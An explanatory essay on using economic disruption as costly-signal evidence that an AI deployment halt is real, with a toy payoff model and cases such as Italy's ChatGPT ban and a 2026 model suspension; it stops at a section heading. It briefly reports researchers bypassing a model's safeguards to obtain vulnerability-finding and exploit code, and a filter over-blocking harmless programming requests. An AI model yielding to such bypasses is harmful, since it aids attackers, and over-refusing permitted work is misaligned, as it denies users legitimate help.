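# Economic disruption as evidence that an AI halt is real

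## What kind of AI halt would disrupt an economy

An AI halt is a decision by a government or a company to stop building or running artificial intelligence systems, usually because the people in charge have come to think the systems are dangerous. Since 2025 researchers have published detailed plans for halts that would bind both the United States and China, and every such plan has to explain how either country could know that the other had stopped. Most answers involve inspectors and the tracking of AI chips, methods that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies. Economic disruption is cruder evidence, but an outsider can gather it without entering a data centre. The reasoning is that a society that relies on AI cannot switch it off without disruption, so if there is no disruption, the AI is probably still running.

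Suppose a government announces that it has switched off every commercial AI service on its territory. A rival government without access to the data centres can look for disruption elsewhere in the economy. If the first country's firms had handed much of their customer support, programming and paperwork to AI, then within days callers should be waiting longer, software firms should be missing release dates, and temporary office staffing agencies should be raising their rates. If weeks go by and none of this happens, the rival has some reason to doubt the announcement.

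The halting party is the country that announces the halt, and the verifier is the rival that must judge whether the halt is real. The verifier can treat economic disruption as evidence only if a real halt would cause visible disruption and a false one would not. A real halt might cause little visible disruption if the halting party relied on AI less than everyone supposed, had prepared for the halt, or stopped something the public never used. In the last case, looking for broken services would not help the verifier.

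### What stops, and who notices

AI companies use their chips for two main purposes, training and inference. Training produces a model, and for the most advanced models it takes an enormous amount of computing. The statistician William Fithian wrote in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Inference runs a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, and it is the only one of the two that customers use directly.

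A training halt stops the development of new models while existing ones keep running. A deployment halt switches off, or sharply cuts, the AI systems that people and firms already use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes a similar distinction between the capacity to restrict training and the capacity to restrict inference, and treats post-training, the further training of a finished model, as a third case. If dangerous systems already exist, limits on training would come too late, and governments would have to control inference.

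A training halt leaves users with the models they already have. They miss out on a better model they might have had next year, but they don't complain about that. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in The Indian Express, reported that OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks in the summer of 2026 before releasing it to a limited set of users. Customers lost nothing during the pause because they did not yet have the model.

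A training halt might instead reduce chip orders and the share prices of companies whose value depends on future models. But investors mostly know only what the halting party has told them, so a false announcement that the market believes can lower share prices as much as a real halt. The verifier is looking for effects of the AI itself being off, which in practice means effects on services and the people who use them.

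Deployment halts vary in how much AI service they remove. A throttled service still runs, but more slowly, for fewer people, or with a cap on each person's use. Firms would presumably give up their least valuable uses first, so halving the supply of AI should do much less than half the harm of removing it. A verifier who expects the collapse that would follow a complete shutdown could see the mild inconvenience of a throttle and wrongly conclude that nothing happened.

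US legislators have been writing bills that would permit several kinds of AI halt. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of suspending them or shutting them down, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026) adds that companies would have to be able to throttle their models and that senior federal officials could order a shutdown. The two outlets describe another bill, the FRONTIER Act, differently. In WLRN's account, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development, which is a training halt. In Mother Jones' account, the secretary could shut down the use of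 frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, which is a deployment halt. Because a press summary may not settle which kind of halt an order imposes, a verifier should read the order itself before looking at economic data.

Nobody knows whether a complete shutdown would work as ordered. Stephen Casper, who studies AI governance at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Mother Jones that he knew of no public evidence of AI companies doing "anything equivalent to a fire drill". A company could announce a full deployment halt in good faith and achieve only a partial one.

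The disruption also depends on who halts. When one company withdraws a model, as Anthropic did in suspending Claude Fable 5, its customers can go to a competitor. Such substitution can also mean returning to an older model, running a model on one's own machine, or using human labour. A national deployment halt also shuts down domestic competitors' services, though foreign ones may remain available unless the government blocks them. Even then, some AI would keep running. Companies have released the weights of many capable models (the files needed to run them), and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider it infeasible to stop people from using those models. A halt described as complete can therefore still leave some AI in use. The public would feel a complete national deployment halt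 most strongly, would feel one company's halt until users had switched, and might not notice a throttle.

### Why most pause plans would leave no trace

Researchers' most detailed plans are for training halts. One example is the November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to forestall artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Members would ban new training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor runs between 10^22 and that limit. Clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in declared facilities under inspection.

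DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use, took roughly four times as much computation to train as the treaty's limit allows. Yet the drafters do not propose to withdraw such models. In their notes on the treaty, they say there are legitimate reasons to keep using chips for existing services such as ChatGPT. They have a diplomatic reason, since a country has more incentive to sign if it is allowed to keep its AI industry running under supervision. They also have a technical reason, since inspectors can tell whether someone is creating a new AI much more easily than they can tell whether an existing AI is doing something dangerous.

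A training halt could still disrupt the economy through one clause, which requires owners to power off any group of chips that inspectors cannot confirm is free of forbidden work. Inspectors must then keep checking that the chips stay off. Scher and colleagues think such shutdowns are a real possibility because current chips lack secure means of remote monitoring. If enough data centres shut down at once, the training halt would become a partial deployment halt. But the verifier would already have inspectors on site, so it would learn little more from queues at a call centre.

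The "hardwired pause", proposed in October 2026 by more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere, would reach the same result through hardware. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead, which would run approved existing models efficiently but be impractical for training new ones. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, say in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that such a pause could last a decade or more while countries continued to benefit economically from inference. The older training-capable chips would gradually go out of service.

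Some plans might make AI more available to the public. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, includes a temporary pause in which companies must devote all their computing power to outside customers and leave idle whatever they cannot sell. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are less sure that slowing down is wise, but they also want any intervention to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and ideally to speed it up. If a country adopted and followed rules like these, its users might see shorter waits and lower prices.

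Under a halt of this type, a lack of disruption is not evidence for or against compliance. A party that complied and one that cheated would both have working AI services, so the verifier would see no disruption in either case. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to get well past today's frontier, and would have to persuade the world that the chips were doing something else, such as lucrative inference. A booming AI service sector would make that explanation more believable.

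The argument from disruption therefore covers only deployment halts. Few of the published plans call for one, but the argument still applies to some cases. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define a "Halt" as a worldwide moratorium on both the development and the deployment of frontier AI. Depending on how governments read "frontier", that could mean withdrawing models that firms already rely on. A deployment halt is probably more likely to come from an emergency. If a model already in service turned out to be able to cause a catastrophe, stopping the training of its successors would not help, and governments would have to restrict the model itself. The kill-switch bills are for situations like this, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some indication that such measures could win supermajorities in Congress.

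### Adoption and dependence

To estimate how much disruption to expect when a country switches off the AI systems its people use, a verifier needs to know the country's dependence on AI. Dependence is how much output or service the country loses when AI is gone and users have switched to whatever else they can. Adoption, the share of people or firms that use AI at all, does not measure that loss.

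Firms that use AI can differ in how much a halt would disrupt them. A hypothetical marketing agency uses a chatbot to draft emails, while a hypothetical insurer uses AI to sort every incoming claim and has laid off the clerks who used to do it. A survey would count each firm as one adopter. If both firms lost access to AI, the agency's staff would write their own emails, but the insurer's claims would pile up until it could hire and train people.

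A rough formula makes the point general. Let *a* be the share of firms that use AI, *l* the share of its output that a typical user would lose if it had no alternative, and *s* the fraction of that loss that substitution makes good. If firms are of similar size, the economy loses about

*a* × *l* × (1 − *s*).

A verifier who knows only how many firms use AI cannot predict how much a halt would disrupt the economy. In one hypothetical country, 40% of firms use AI, each would lose 5% of its output in a halt, and substitution would recover 80% of the loss, so the economy would shrink by 0.4%. In a second, only 5% of firms use AI, but each would lose 30% of its output and could recover a tenth of the loss. That economy would shrink by 1.35%, more than three times as much, with one eighth of the adoption. This calculation leaves out how one firm's failure spreads to its customers, which would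 matter a lot if the dependent firms were banks or hospitals.

Dependence also changes over time. In the first days after a halt, *s* is small because people have not yet found alternatives, and it grows as they find them. Over years of AI use, dependence can rise even while adoption stays flat, because firms may lose the staff who knew how to manage without AI. A quiet economy in a country with high adoption is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the country is lying about its halt, at least until the verifier has some idea of how much the country's firms would lose.

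### Why a rival's word is not enough

A halt between governments that trust one another would need little checking. In arms control, and in the AI plans that borrow from it, verification means checking a promise well enough to satisfy someone who assumes the other side may be lying. Scher and colleagues expect the two leading powers, China and the United States, to each assume that the other is hiding chips. Verification also helps a country that is telling the truth. Fithian and Wesley Holliday study a case in which each country wants to pause if it can be confident the other is pausing, and Fithian told Nautilus that a country that cannot demonstrate its own compliance will struggle to get an agreement in the first place.

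A state could gain in several ways by falsely claiming to have halted its AI. It would keep the output it would lose in a real deployment halt, and might persuade its rival to give up its own. A convincing pretence would also bring the agreement's rewards and avoid its penalties. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding members with security and access to AI infrastructure, and pressing holdouts with sanctions. They also estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. When leads are that short, secretly using AI for research for a few months while a rival's is switched off could change who is ahead.

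A government could also fake a halt by cutting off public access to AI while keeping a small hidden cluster for its laboratories or its army. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inference requires relatively few chips, which makes it hard to be confident about what undeclared clusters are doing. Callers would wait longer and release dates would slip, so a verifier would correctly conclude that the public had lost its AI, but would be wrong to conclude that the whole country had.

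Companies have similar motives on a smaller scale. They told legislators and reporters in 2026 that slowing down without common rules would mean falling behind less careful competitors, and a company under a shutdown order would also lose revenue every day. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defied the commerce secretary could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN. Those penalties would give companies more reason to comply, but they would also give a company that defied an order more reason to hide it.

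The prospect of future dealings weighs against all this. In the English text of their article, published in Mint, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that states could be tempted to defect if the gains from AI are great. They answer that governments are playing a repeated game, in which a cheat may gain much less today than it loses when the agreement collapses. They are writing about training, but the reasoning applies equally to a deployment halt. It assumes that the other side finds out soon enough to respond. Disruption is relevant here because an honest deployment halt visibly hurts the party that carries it out, and a government that is only pretending would rather avoid that harm.

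## Why disruption might tell a real halt from a faked one

A government that has switched off its AI and one that is only pretending to have done so can easily publish the same announcement. A verifier therefore needs evidence that only the honest government would find worthwhile to produce, which economists call a costly signal. The disruption that follows a deployment halt may be one.

Theorists of costly signals mostly had job applicants and states threatening war in mind. Their conditions for a credible signal also apply to an AI halt, but disruption meets them only sometimes.

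### When a price makes a claim believable

The basic theory comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. In its example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but more productive workers find it easier, so reaching a level *y* of education costs them *y*/2 and costs the others *y*.

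The employer pays 2 to anyone with an education level of at least *y\** and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who qualifies ends up with 2 − *y\**, which is less than the 1 available without studying if *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker who qualifies ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 if *y\** is below 2. So if *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study, and the employer is right to treat education as a sign of productivity. This is called separation, where two kinds of people reveal which kind they are by acting differently.

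Employers can use education to tell more productive workers from less productive ones only if it costs the less productive workers more. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. But Spence also showed that this difference is not enough. Suppose workers can buy only one unit of education or three. Three units cost the more productive workers more than the extra pay is worth, and one unit is cheap enough that less productive workers would buy it too. A government deciding whether to halt faces a similar problem. It can choose how much AI to switch off, but not how much its economy already relies on AI, so the economic cost of halting may be too high for a sincere government to accept, or low enough that an insincere one would accept it too.

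Employers in Spence's model also revise their expectations as they see how well their hires perform, until their beliefs about educated applicants match what they find. A verifier judging the first national deployment halt would have no such experience to learn from. Spence pointed out that an employer can keep a false belief about a level of education that nobody chooses, because no applicant with that education appears to disprove it. A verifier could be wrong about what a real halt looks like for the same reason.

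### Disruption as an index

Spence took his distinction between signals and indices from the political scientist Robert Jervis, author of *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). For Spence, a signal is an observable characteristic that a person can change, such as education, and an index is one they cannot, such as age. Jervis used the words a little differently. According to Jack Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000), Jervis's signals were statements of intent made "on the cheap", and his indices were evidence of expected behaviour "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake". Political scientists now tend to call Jervis's signals cheap talk and his indices costly signals.

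Disruption looks like an index because it is a by-product of the halt. A government that turns off AI models doesn't intend to lengthen call-centre queues, but they lengthen because the software that was answering the calls is gone. A signal in Spence's sense need not be deliberate either, since a student can get a degree without thinking about what employers will infer from it. *Decoding Intentions*, a study of costly signals in AI policy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also warns that not all signals are intentional.

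The ideal index is one that someone faking a halt cannot produce. *Signaling Games* (2007), an encyclopedia entry by the economist Joel Sobel, uses the term "verifiable information game" for situations where each type of player has a signal that no other type can send. A queue at a call centre is less conclusive, because a government can create one by telling the operators to stay at home. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which is about how AI developers can show good conduct, uses the word "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for.

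How hard evidence is to fake can change. A tailored cover letter was once decent evidence that an applicant wanted the job, because writing one took an evening. It is weaker evidence now that a chatbot can write one in seconds. Disruption might also become weaker evidence if verifiers were known to rely on it, because a halting party that knew which figures its rival was watching would have a reason to manipulate them.

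Spence observed in a footnote that people could in principle change some characteristics but don't, because doing so costs much more than it gains, and that these characteristics become indices in effect. His example was home ownership in the market for loans, since hardly anyone would buy a house just to impress a lender. By this standard, disruption is an index as long as staging it to make a false halt look real costs much more than being believed is worth.

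### Disruption as a cost paid in instalments

Political scientists have also sorted costly signals by when the sender bears the cost. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a commitment credible. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they go back on their word, for instance by making a public threat that would embarrass them if they dropped it.

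Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that sinking costs and tying hands differ both in when the cost is incurred and in whether it is conditional. Sinking costs means incurring a cost now, whatever happens next, while tying hands means incurring one later, and only after breaking one's word. Quek named the other two possible combinations instalment costs and reducible costs. Each of the four mechanisms has a rough counterpart in a deployment halt.

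| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example from international relations | Counterpart in a deployment halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens next | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Output already lost since the halt began |
| Tied hands | Later, only if the sender breaks its word | A public threat that would embarrass a leader who backed down | Sanctions on a party caught running its AI |
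| Instalment cost | Later, whatever happens next | Staffing and guarding the base every year | Output lost in each further week |
| Reducible cost | Now, with some of it recovered if the sender keeps its word | Evacuating families before a possible war | Rehiring clerks before switching off the AI |

Disruption is mainly an instalment cost, because the halting party keeps incurring it for as long as the AI stays off. Instalments can easily exceed the initial outlay. Quek cites a figure of $384 million for building the special facilities that nuclear weapons need at allied air bases, and estimates that one such base costs about $260 million a year to maintain. CSET's examples of instalment costs in AI are sustained verification of AI systems and tools that account for how data centres use their chips. CSET does not list economic disruption as an example under any of the four mechanisms. Treating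 disruption as evidence of a halt extends this theory, and neither Spence nor Quek makes that argument.

Instalments are a weaker signal if the sender can stop paying them. Quek distinguishes instalments the sender cannot escape from those it might, and thinks the second kind may need tied hands to back them up. A halt is the second kind, because a government can usually switch its models back on.

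The reducible costs in the table's last row point to evidence that a verifier could easily overlook. Quek argues that paying part of the cost of an action in advance makes the action cheaper and so more believable, like packing one's bags before threatening to move out. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and this was among the reports Khrushchev received just before he wrote to propose a settlement. A government that rehires claims clerks and retrains programmers before a halt is making the same kind of preparation. But those clerks will also process claims once the AI is off, so the better a sincere government prepares, the less disruption its halt will cause. A verifier should therefore look for preparations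 as well as breakdowns.

In December 2017, Quek tested how large a cost must be before people believe a threat, using 1,707 American adults recruited online. They all read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one of the four mechanisms and to a signal costing 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly", then asked how likely X was to carry out its threat. Sunk costs, tied hands and instalments made the threat more credible only when the cost was 10, while reducible costs did so even at 2.

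If officials think like these respondents, a mildly inconvenient halt might persuade a rival no more than a press release would. The experiment was about threats, though, and the respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake. Quek cites another study in which very senior decision-makers reacted much as the public did, but also an earlier experiment of his own in which people were no more likely to back down when the other side had sunk costs.

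### The halting party's choice

A small model, built along the lines of Spence's, can show when disruption would separate an honest government from a pretender. It has four quantities:

- *V* is what the halting party gains by being believed, such as a rival's own halt, a treaty's rewards or relief from sanctions.
- *M* is the benefit it gets from really halting, whether or not anyone believes it. A government that fears its own AI systems has a large *M*.
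- *D* is what it loses in a real halt.
- *S* is what it would cost to stage disruption convincing enough to fool the verifier.

A sincere government that halts and is believed ends up with *V* + *M* − *D*, so it halts if *V* + *M* is greater than *D*. An insincere government has no interest in halting for its own sake, so its *M* is zero. If it stages disruption and is believed, it ends up with *V* − *S*, so it stages if *V* is greater than *S*. Disruption separates the two governments only when both of these conditions hold:

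*S* > *V* and *D* < *V* + *M*.

In an invented example, *V* is 50, *M* is 30, *D* is 70 and *S* is 60. The sincere government gains 50 + 30 − 70 = 10 by halting. The insincere one would lose 10 by staging and 20 by really halting, so it does neither. A verifier who sees disruption can therefore conclude that the halt is real.

Now suppose staging costs only 20. The insincere government gains 30 by faking, so it fakes, and the verifier sees disruption whether or not the halt is real. When faking is cheap enough, even a sincere government, which wants its AI off, can do better by lying. Here it would gain 10 from an honest halt and 30 from a false one, because the false halt saves it 70 in disruption but costs 20 to stage and forfeits *M*.

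If the verifier ignores the disruption, a sincere government loses 70 from the disruption and gains only its own benefit of 30, leaving it 40 worse off. A government that expects disbelief will therefore not halt unless it fears its AI so much that *M* alone exceeds *D*. Unlike the threats in most of the signalling literature, which may never have to be carried out if they work, a real halt disrupts the economy even when everything goes well.

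There is also a ceiling on *S*. An insincere government can always produce perfectly convincing disruption by really switching everything off, which costs *D*. Staging therefore never costs more than *D*, and separation requires

*V* < *S* ≤ *D* < *V* + *M*.

The disruption has to cost the halting party more than it gains by being believed, and *M*, the value it places on halting for its own sake, has to make up the difference. A government that halts only in exchange for something has an *M* of zero, so no level of disruption can meet both conditions. Disruption is therefore best at identifying governments that are frightened of their own AI, and it is of little use when a halt is simply a trade.

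### Too little dependence and too much

Both *D* and *S* should rise with a country's dependence on AI, because a real halt does more damage to a more dependent country, and a pretender there has more damage to imitate.

Suppose dependence doubles in the original example, and *D* and *S* double with it, to 140 and 120. The sincere government would now lose 60 by halting, and the pretender would lose 70 by faking a halt. Neither would act, so there would be no fake halt to mislead the verifier, but no real one either. If dependence halves instead, *D* is 35 and *S* is 30. The sincere government would gain 45 by halting and the pretender would gain 20 by faking, so disruption would no longer distinguish them. With these numbers, disruption works as evidence only when dependence is between about 0.83 and 1.14 times its original level. Below that range the pretender gains by faking a halt, and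 above it the sincere government loses by halting.

The band exists only if *S*, as a fraction of *D*, is larger than *V* divided by *V* + *M*, which in the example is 50/80, or 62.5%. Staging at 60 against a real loss of 70 gives about 86%, well above that threshold. Staging at 20 gives about 29%, so dependence would have to rise to two and a half times its level before faking stopped being worthwhile, and a sincere government would have given up on halting well before then. The verifier should therefore care less about how large the loss from a halt would be than about how cheaply someone could fake it.

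All of this assumes that *V* and *M* stay put while dependence changes, which is doubtful. A country that runs more of its hospitals and power stations on AI has more to fear if that AI turns out to be dangerous, so its *M* could well rise. *V* could rise too, if a country that relies heavily on AI also has a powerful AI industry that its rival would pay a lot to see stopped. The band looks different in each case:

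| What rises in proportion to dependence | Levels of dependence at which disruption separates (original example = 1) |
|---|---|
| *D* and *S* only | 0.83 to 1.14 |
| *D*, *S* and *M* | 0.83 to 1.25 |
| *D*, *S* and *V* | anything up to 1.5 |
| All four | any level |

Disruption is probably informative only within some band of dependence, though nobody has measured any of the four quantities for a real country. If everything rose together, there would be no band, and disruption would be as informative in a lightly dependent country as in a heavily dependent one. That seems unlikely, because much of *V* is the value of getting the rival to stop, which depends on the rival's AI rather than the halting party's own. *M* may not follow dependence closely either, since a country's most dangerous model might be one its laboratories have never released.

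### Assumptions that favour the honest

The model gives the sincere and insincere governments the same *V*. This favors the verifier, because a pretender that persuades its rival to halt also gains a lead, which a sincere government does not. If that lead raises the pretender's gain from 50 to 65, staging the disruption at a cost of 60 becomes profitable. Disruption then no longer distinguishes a real halt from a faked one, even though nothing has changed for the sincere government.

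Disruption may also mostly harm people who didn't decide on the halt. A costly signal works because the sender bears the loss, but here it is callers who wait on hold and patients whose appointments slip. If a government doesn't mind much about the public's inconvenience, neither a real halt nor a staged one hurts it much, however bad the damage looks from outside. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. A company that switches off a model loses the revenue from it, while most of the disruption falls on its customers. The verifier therefore needs to estimate how much the disruption harms the people who decide, which may be much less than the harm to the economy.

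Timing is also a difficulty, because the halting party pays its costs monthly but may receive its reward all at once. If the original example is spread over ten months, each month of a real halt costs 7 and brings the sincere government 3 in benefits of its own, while each month of staging costs 6. If the rival hands over its reward at 5 a month, the sincere government gains 1 every month and the pretender loses 1. If the rival is instead convinced after one month and hands over the full 50, the pretender has spent 6, so it is 44 ahead and can stop staging the halt. The sincere government has no more reward to earn, and each further month costs it 4 more than it brings in, so it too has a reason to quietly switch its AI back on. A verifier would do better to release concessions gradually, and only while the evidence continues.

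Telling a real halt from a faked one gets harder as the months pass, because disruption fades as users find substitutes. After half a year, an economy that has adapted to an honest halt might look much like one whose government has secretly restarted its AI.

Penalties for discovered fraud can close some of these gaps by adding tied hands to the instalments. In the earlier case, staging the disruption costs the pretender only 20. If the verifier has a one in four chance of discovering the fraud by other means, the pretender keeps its 50 three times out of four, which is worth 37.5 on average. Subtracting the 20 leaves an expected profit of 17.5, so a penalty above 70 on discovery would be enough to deter it. Governments might not accept such a penalty, though. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on how states make commitments, argues that in practice states avoid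 tying their hands.

Even a very expensive action can be a bluff if it does more than send a message. In models where a signal is purely a sunk cost or purely a way of tying a leader's hands, leaders do not bluff in equilibrium, where each side is doing the best it can given what the other does. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled troop mobilisation, which has to be paid for regardless and also improves the odds of winning a war, and found that bluffing is possible in equilibrium. An AI halt similarly reduces output and shifts the balance of power between the two rivals.

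### Withdrawn services and stopped computing

The most serious gap in the argument is that, even if every disruption is real, a government can cut off the public's access to AI and keep its own AI running. The model shows how much a government could gain by doing this.

In the original example, the government loses 70 from a full halt. Suppose that 45 of this comes from withdrawing public services and 25 from switching off the AI in its laboratories, ministries and armed forces. An insincere government can withdraw the public services and keep the other AI running. It then loses 45 but gains 50 from being believed, a net gain of 5. Staging all the disruption would have left it with a net loss of 10. The best way to deceive a verifier may therefore be a partial halt, and a verifier who was expert at spotting staged queues would find nothing wrong, because the queues would be real.

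Withdrawing public services also frees the chips that were providing them. If an insincere government uses those chips for secret research worth 15 to it, its profit rises to 20, twice what the sincere government gets from a complete halt. AI Futures Project's proposed pause would instead leave fewer chips free by keeping them busy with outside customers. A deployment halt removes those customers, so it needs some other way to establish that the chips are idle.

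A government that faked a halt would lose one excuse, however. A national deployment halt leaves no paying customers, so the government could not pass off a data centre that still draws a great deal of power as commercial inference, the cover story that worried Eichengreen and colleagues. Disruption is more useful when combined with evidence about computing, such as the chip accounting that CSET lists among its instalment costs.

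How much the gap matters depends on the reason for the halt. If the danger is a model that millions of people can use, withdrawing it from the public removes most of the danger, and disruption is evidence that the withdrawal has happened. But if the danger is what a laboratory might build in secret, a country could suffer real and widespread disruption while the dangerous work continued faster than before.

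## What happened when AI services were cut off

Since 2023, people have lost access to particular AI services several times because of government orders or outages. Italy's data protection regulator banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from all its customers. ChatGPT has also failed often enough during stock market hours for finance researchers to study what investors did without it.

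Nobody seriously doubted that these services were off, so the cases can help a verifier estimate how much disruption a real cut-off causes, but they include no faked halt for comparison. Each cut-off also involved only one service or one company's newest models, rather than all the AI in a country.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The case most like a government-ordered deployment halt began on Friday 12 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time,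 so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

A verifier who had read only the directive would have expected American customers to keep their access. But Anthropic's systems couldn't halt as selectively as the government had asked, so the actual cut-off was much wider than the one ordered. In other cases, the cut-off could be narrower than ordered, if a company were unable to cut off everyone the order covered.

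Anyone with an account could confirm the withdrawal by sending Fable 5 a request and seeing it fail. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered the model through their cloud services, so a sceptic could have repeated the test on systems that Anthropic does not run. Where such a test is possible, it takes seconds, and a verifier has little reason to wait for economic signs such as longer call-centre queues. But it works only if outsiders could already use the service. If a government already kept foreigners off its domestic chatbots, a foreign tester would get the same refusal before a halt, during a real one and during a fake one.

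The test also can't detect the loss of a service the public never had. Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had released it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Both models went offline on the same evening, but the public could notice only the loss of Fable 5. Outsiders also couldn't see whether Anthropic's own staff were still using the underlying model. The company said it had removed access for all users, but each customer could check only their own access.

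Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If so, adoption was enormous, but customers can hardly have depended on the model much, because nobody had used it for more than three days. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did competitors' models, so customers could go back to working as they had the previous Monday. In the formula for economic loss, *a* was large, but *s*, the share of the loss that substitution offsets, must have been close to 1.

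Older models could even replace Fable 5 at the task that had alarmed the government. Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it disputed the order, though it also says that US government researchers tested its safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong.

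Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption but gave no figure for it. Any wider economic effect would have been hard to measure. There were only three days of data from before the cut-off, when customers were still trying out a new product. The suspension was also worldwide, so there was no country where users kept the model to compare against those affected by the order.

The suspension ended gradually, which would have made any effect even harder to measure. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June. Subscribers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, but until 7 July they could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to pay with credits. Anthropic had also added a stricter filter, which blocked harmless programming requests more often than before and passed them to Opus 4.8, so some programmers were still partly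 cut off from Fable 5.

The suspension of Fable 5 mainly shows that, when users have good alternatives, a frontier model can be unavailable worldwide for almost three weeks and anyone can confirm it. A suspension after two years of use would be a much better guide to a deployment halt.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, citing privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled the service for users in Italy. The authority lifted the ban on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, and few people are likely to have reorganised their work around it. But the rest of Europe kept its access, so researchers could compare Italians with people who still had the tool.

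They did this with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same days in a similar unaffected group. Suppose that the share of Italian programmers at work on a given day falls from 30% to 24% when the ban begins, while the share in France falls from 30% to 27% because Easter is coming. The Italian figure has dropped by 6 points, but 3 of those would probably have gone anyway, so the method attributes the other 3 to the ban:

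effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (France after − France before).

This comparison works only if the two groups would have moved together without the ban. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they usually check whether the groups moved together in the weeks before the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, applied the method to over 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain on the four working days before the ban and the four after it, stopping before Good Friday. Each developer served as their own baseline, and the main measure was whether a developer did any productive work on GitHub on a given day.

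Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the share of developers active on an average day. That share was about 23%, and the estimated change was a rise of 0.6 percentage points, give or take 1.5. The data were therefore compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 4% in the number of active developers to a rise of 9%. Italians did close about a third fewer issues than usual, a routine task that involves dealing with bug reports and requests for changes. That drop was only marginally significant after the two economists corrected for having tested many outcomes.

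Surprisingly, less experienced users became about 10% more likely to be active on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky defined these users as those with accounts created in 2017 or later. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners bad code. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an experiment in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also say the chatbot may simply have been a distraction.

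Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban and found the opposite. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They counted new projects, saved changes to code, and requests to merge those changes into a project, rather than whether people were active. They matched Italian users with French and Portuguese users who had similar profiles and activity before the ban.

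By this measure, Italian output fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level once ChatGPT was available again. Bonabi and colleagues express this as a 6.4% gain from having ChatGPT. Output fell most among the newest quarter of users, by 15.2%, and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced users showed no significant change.

### One ban, opposite results

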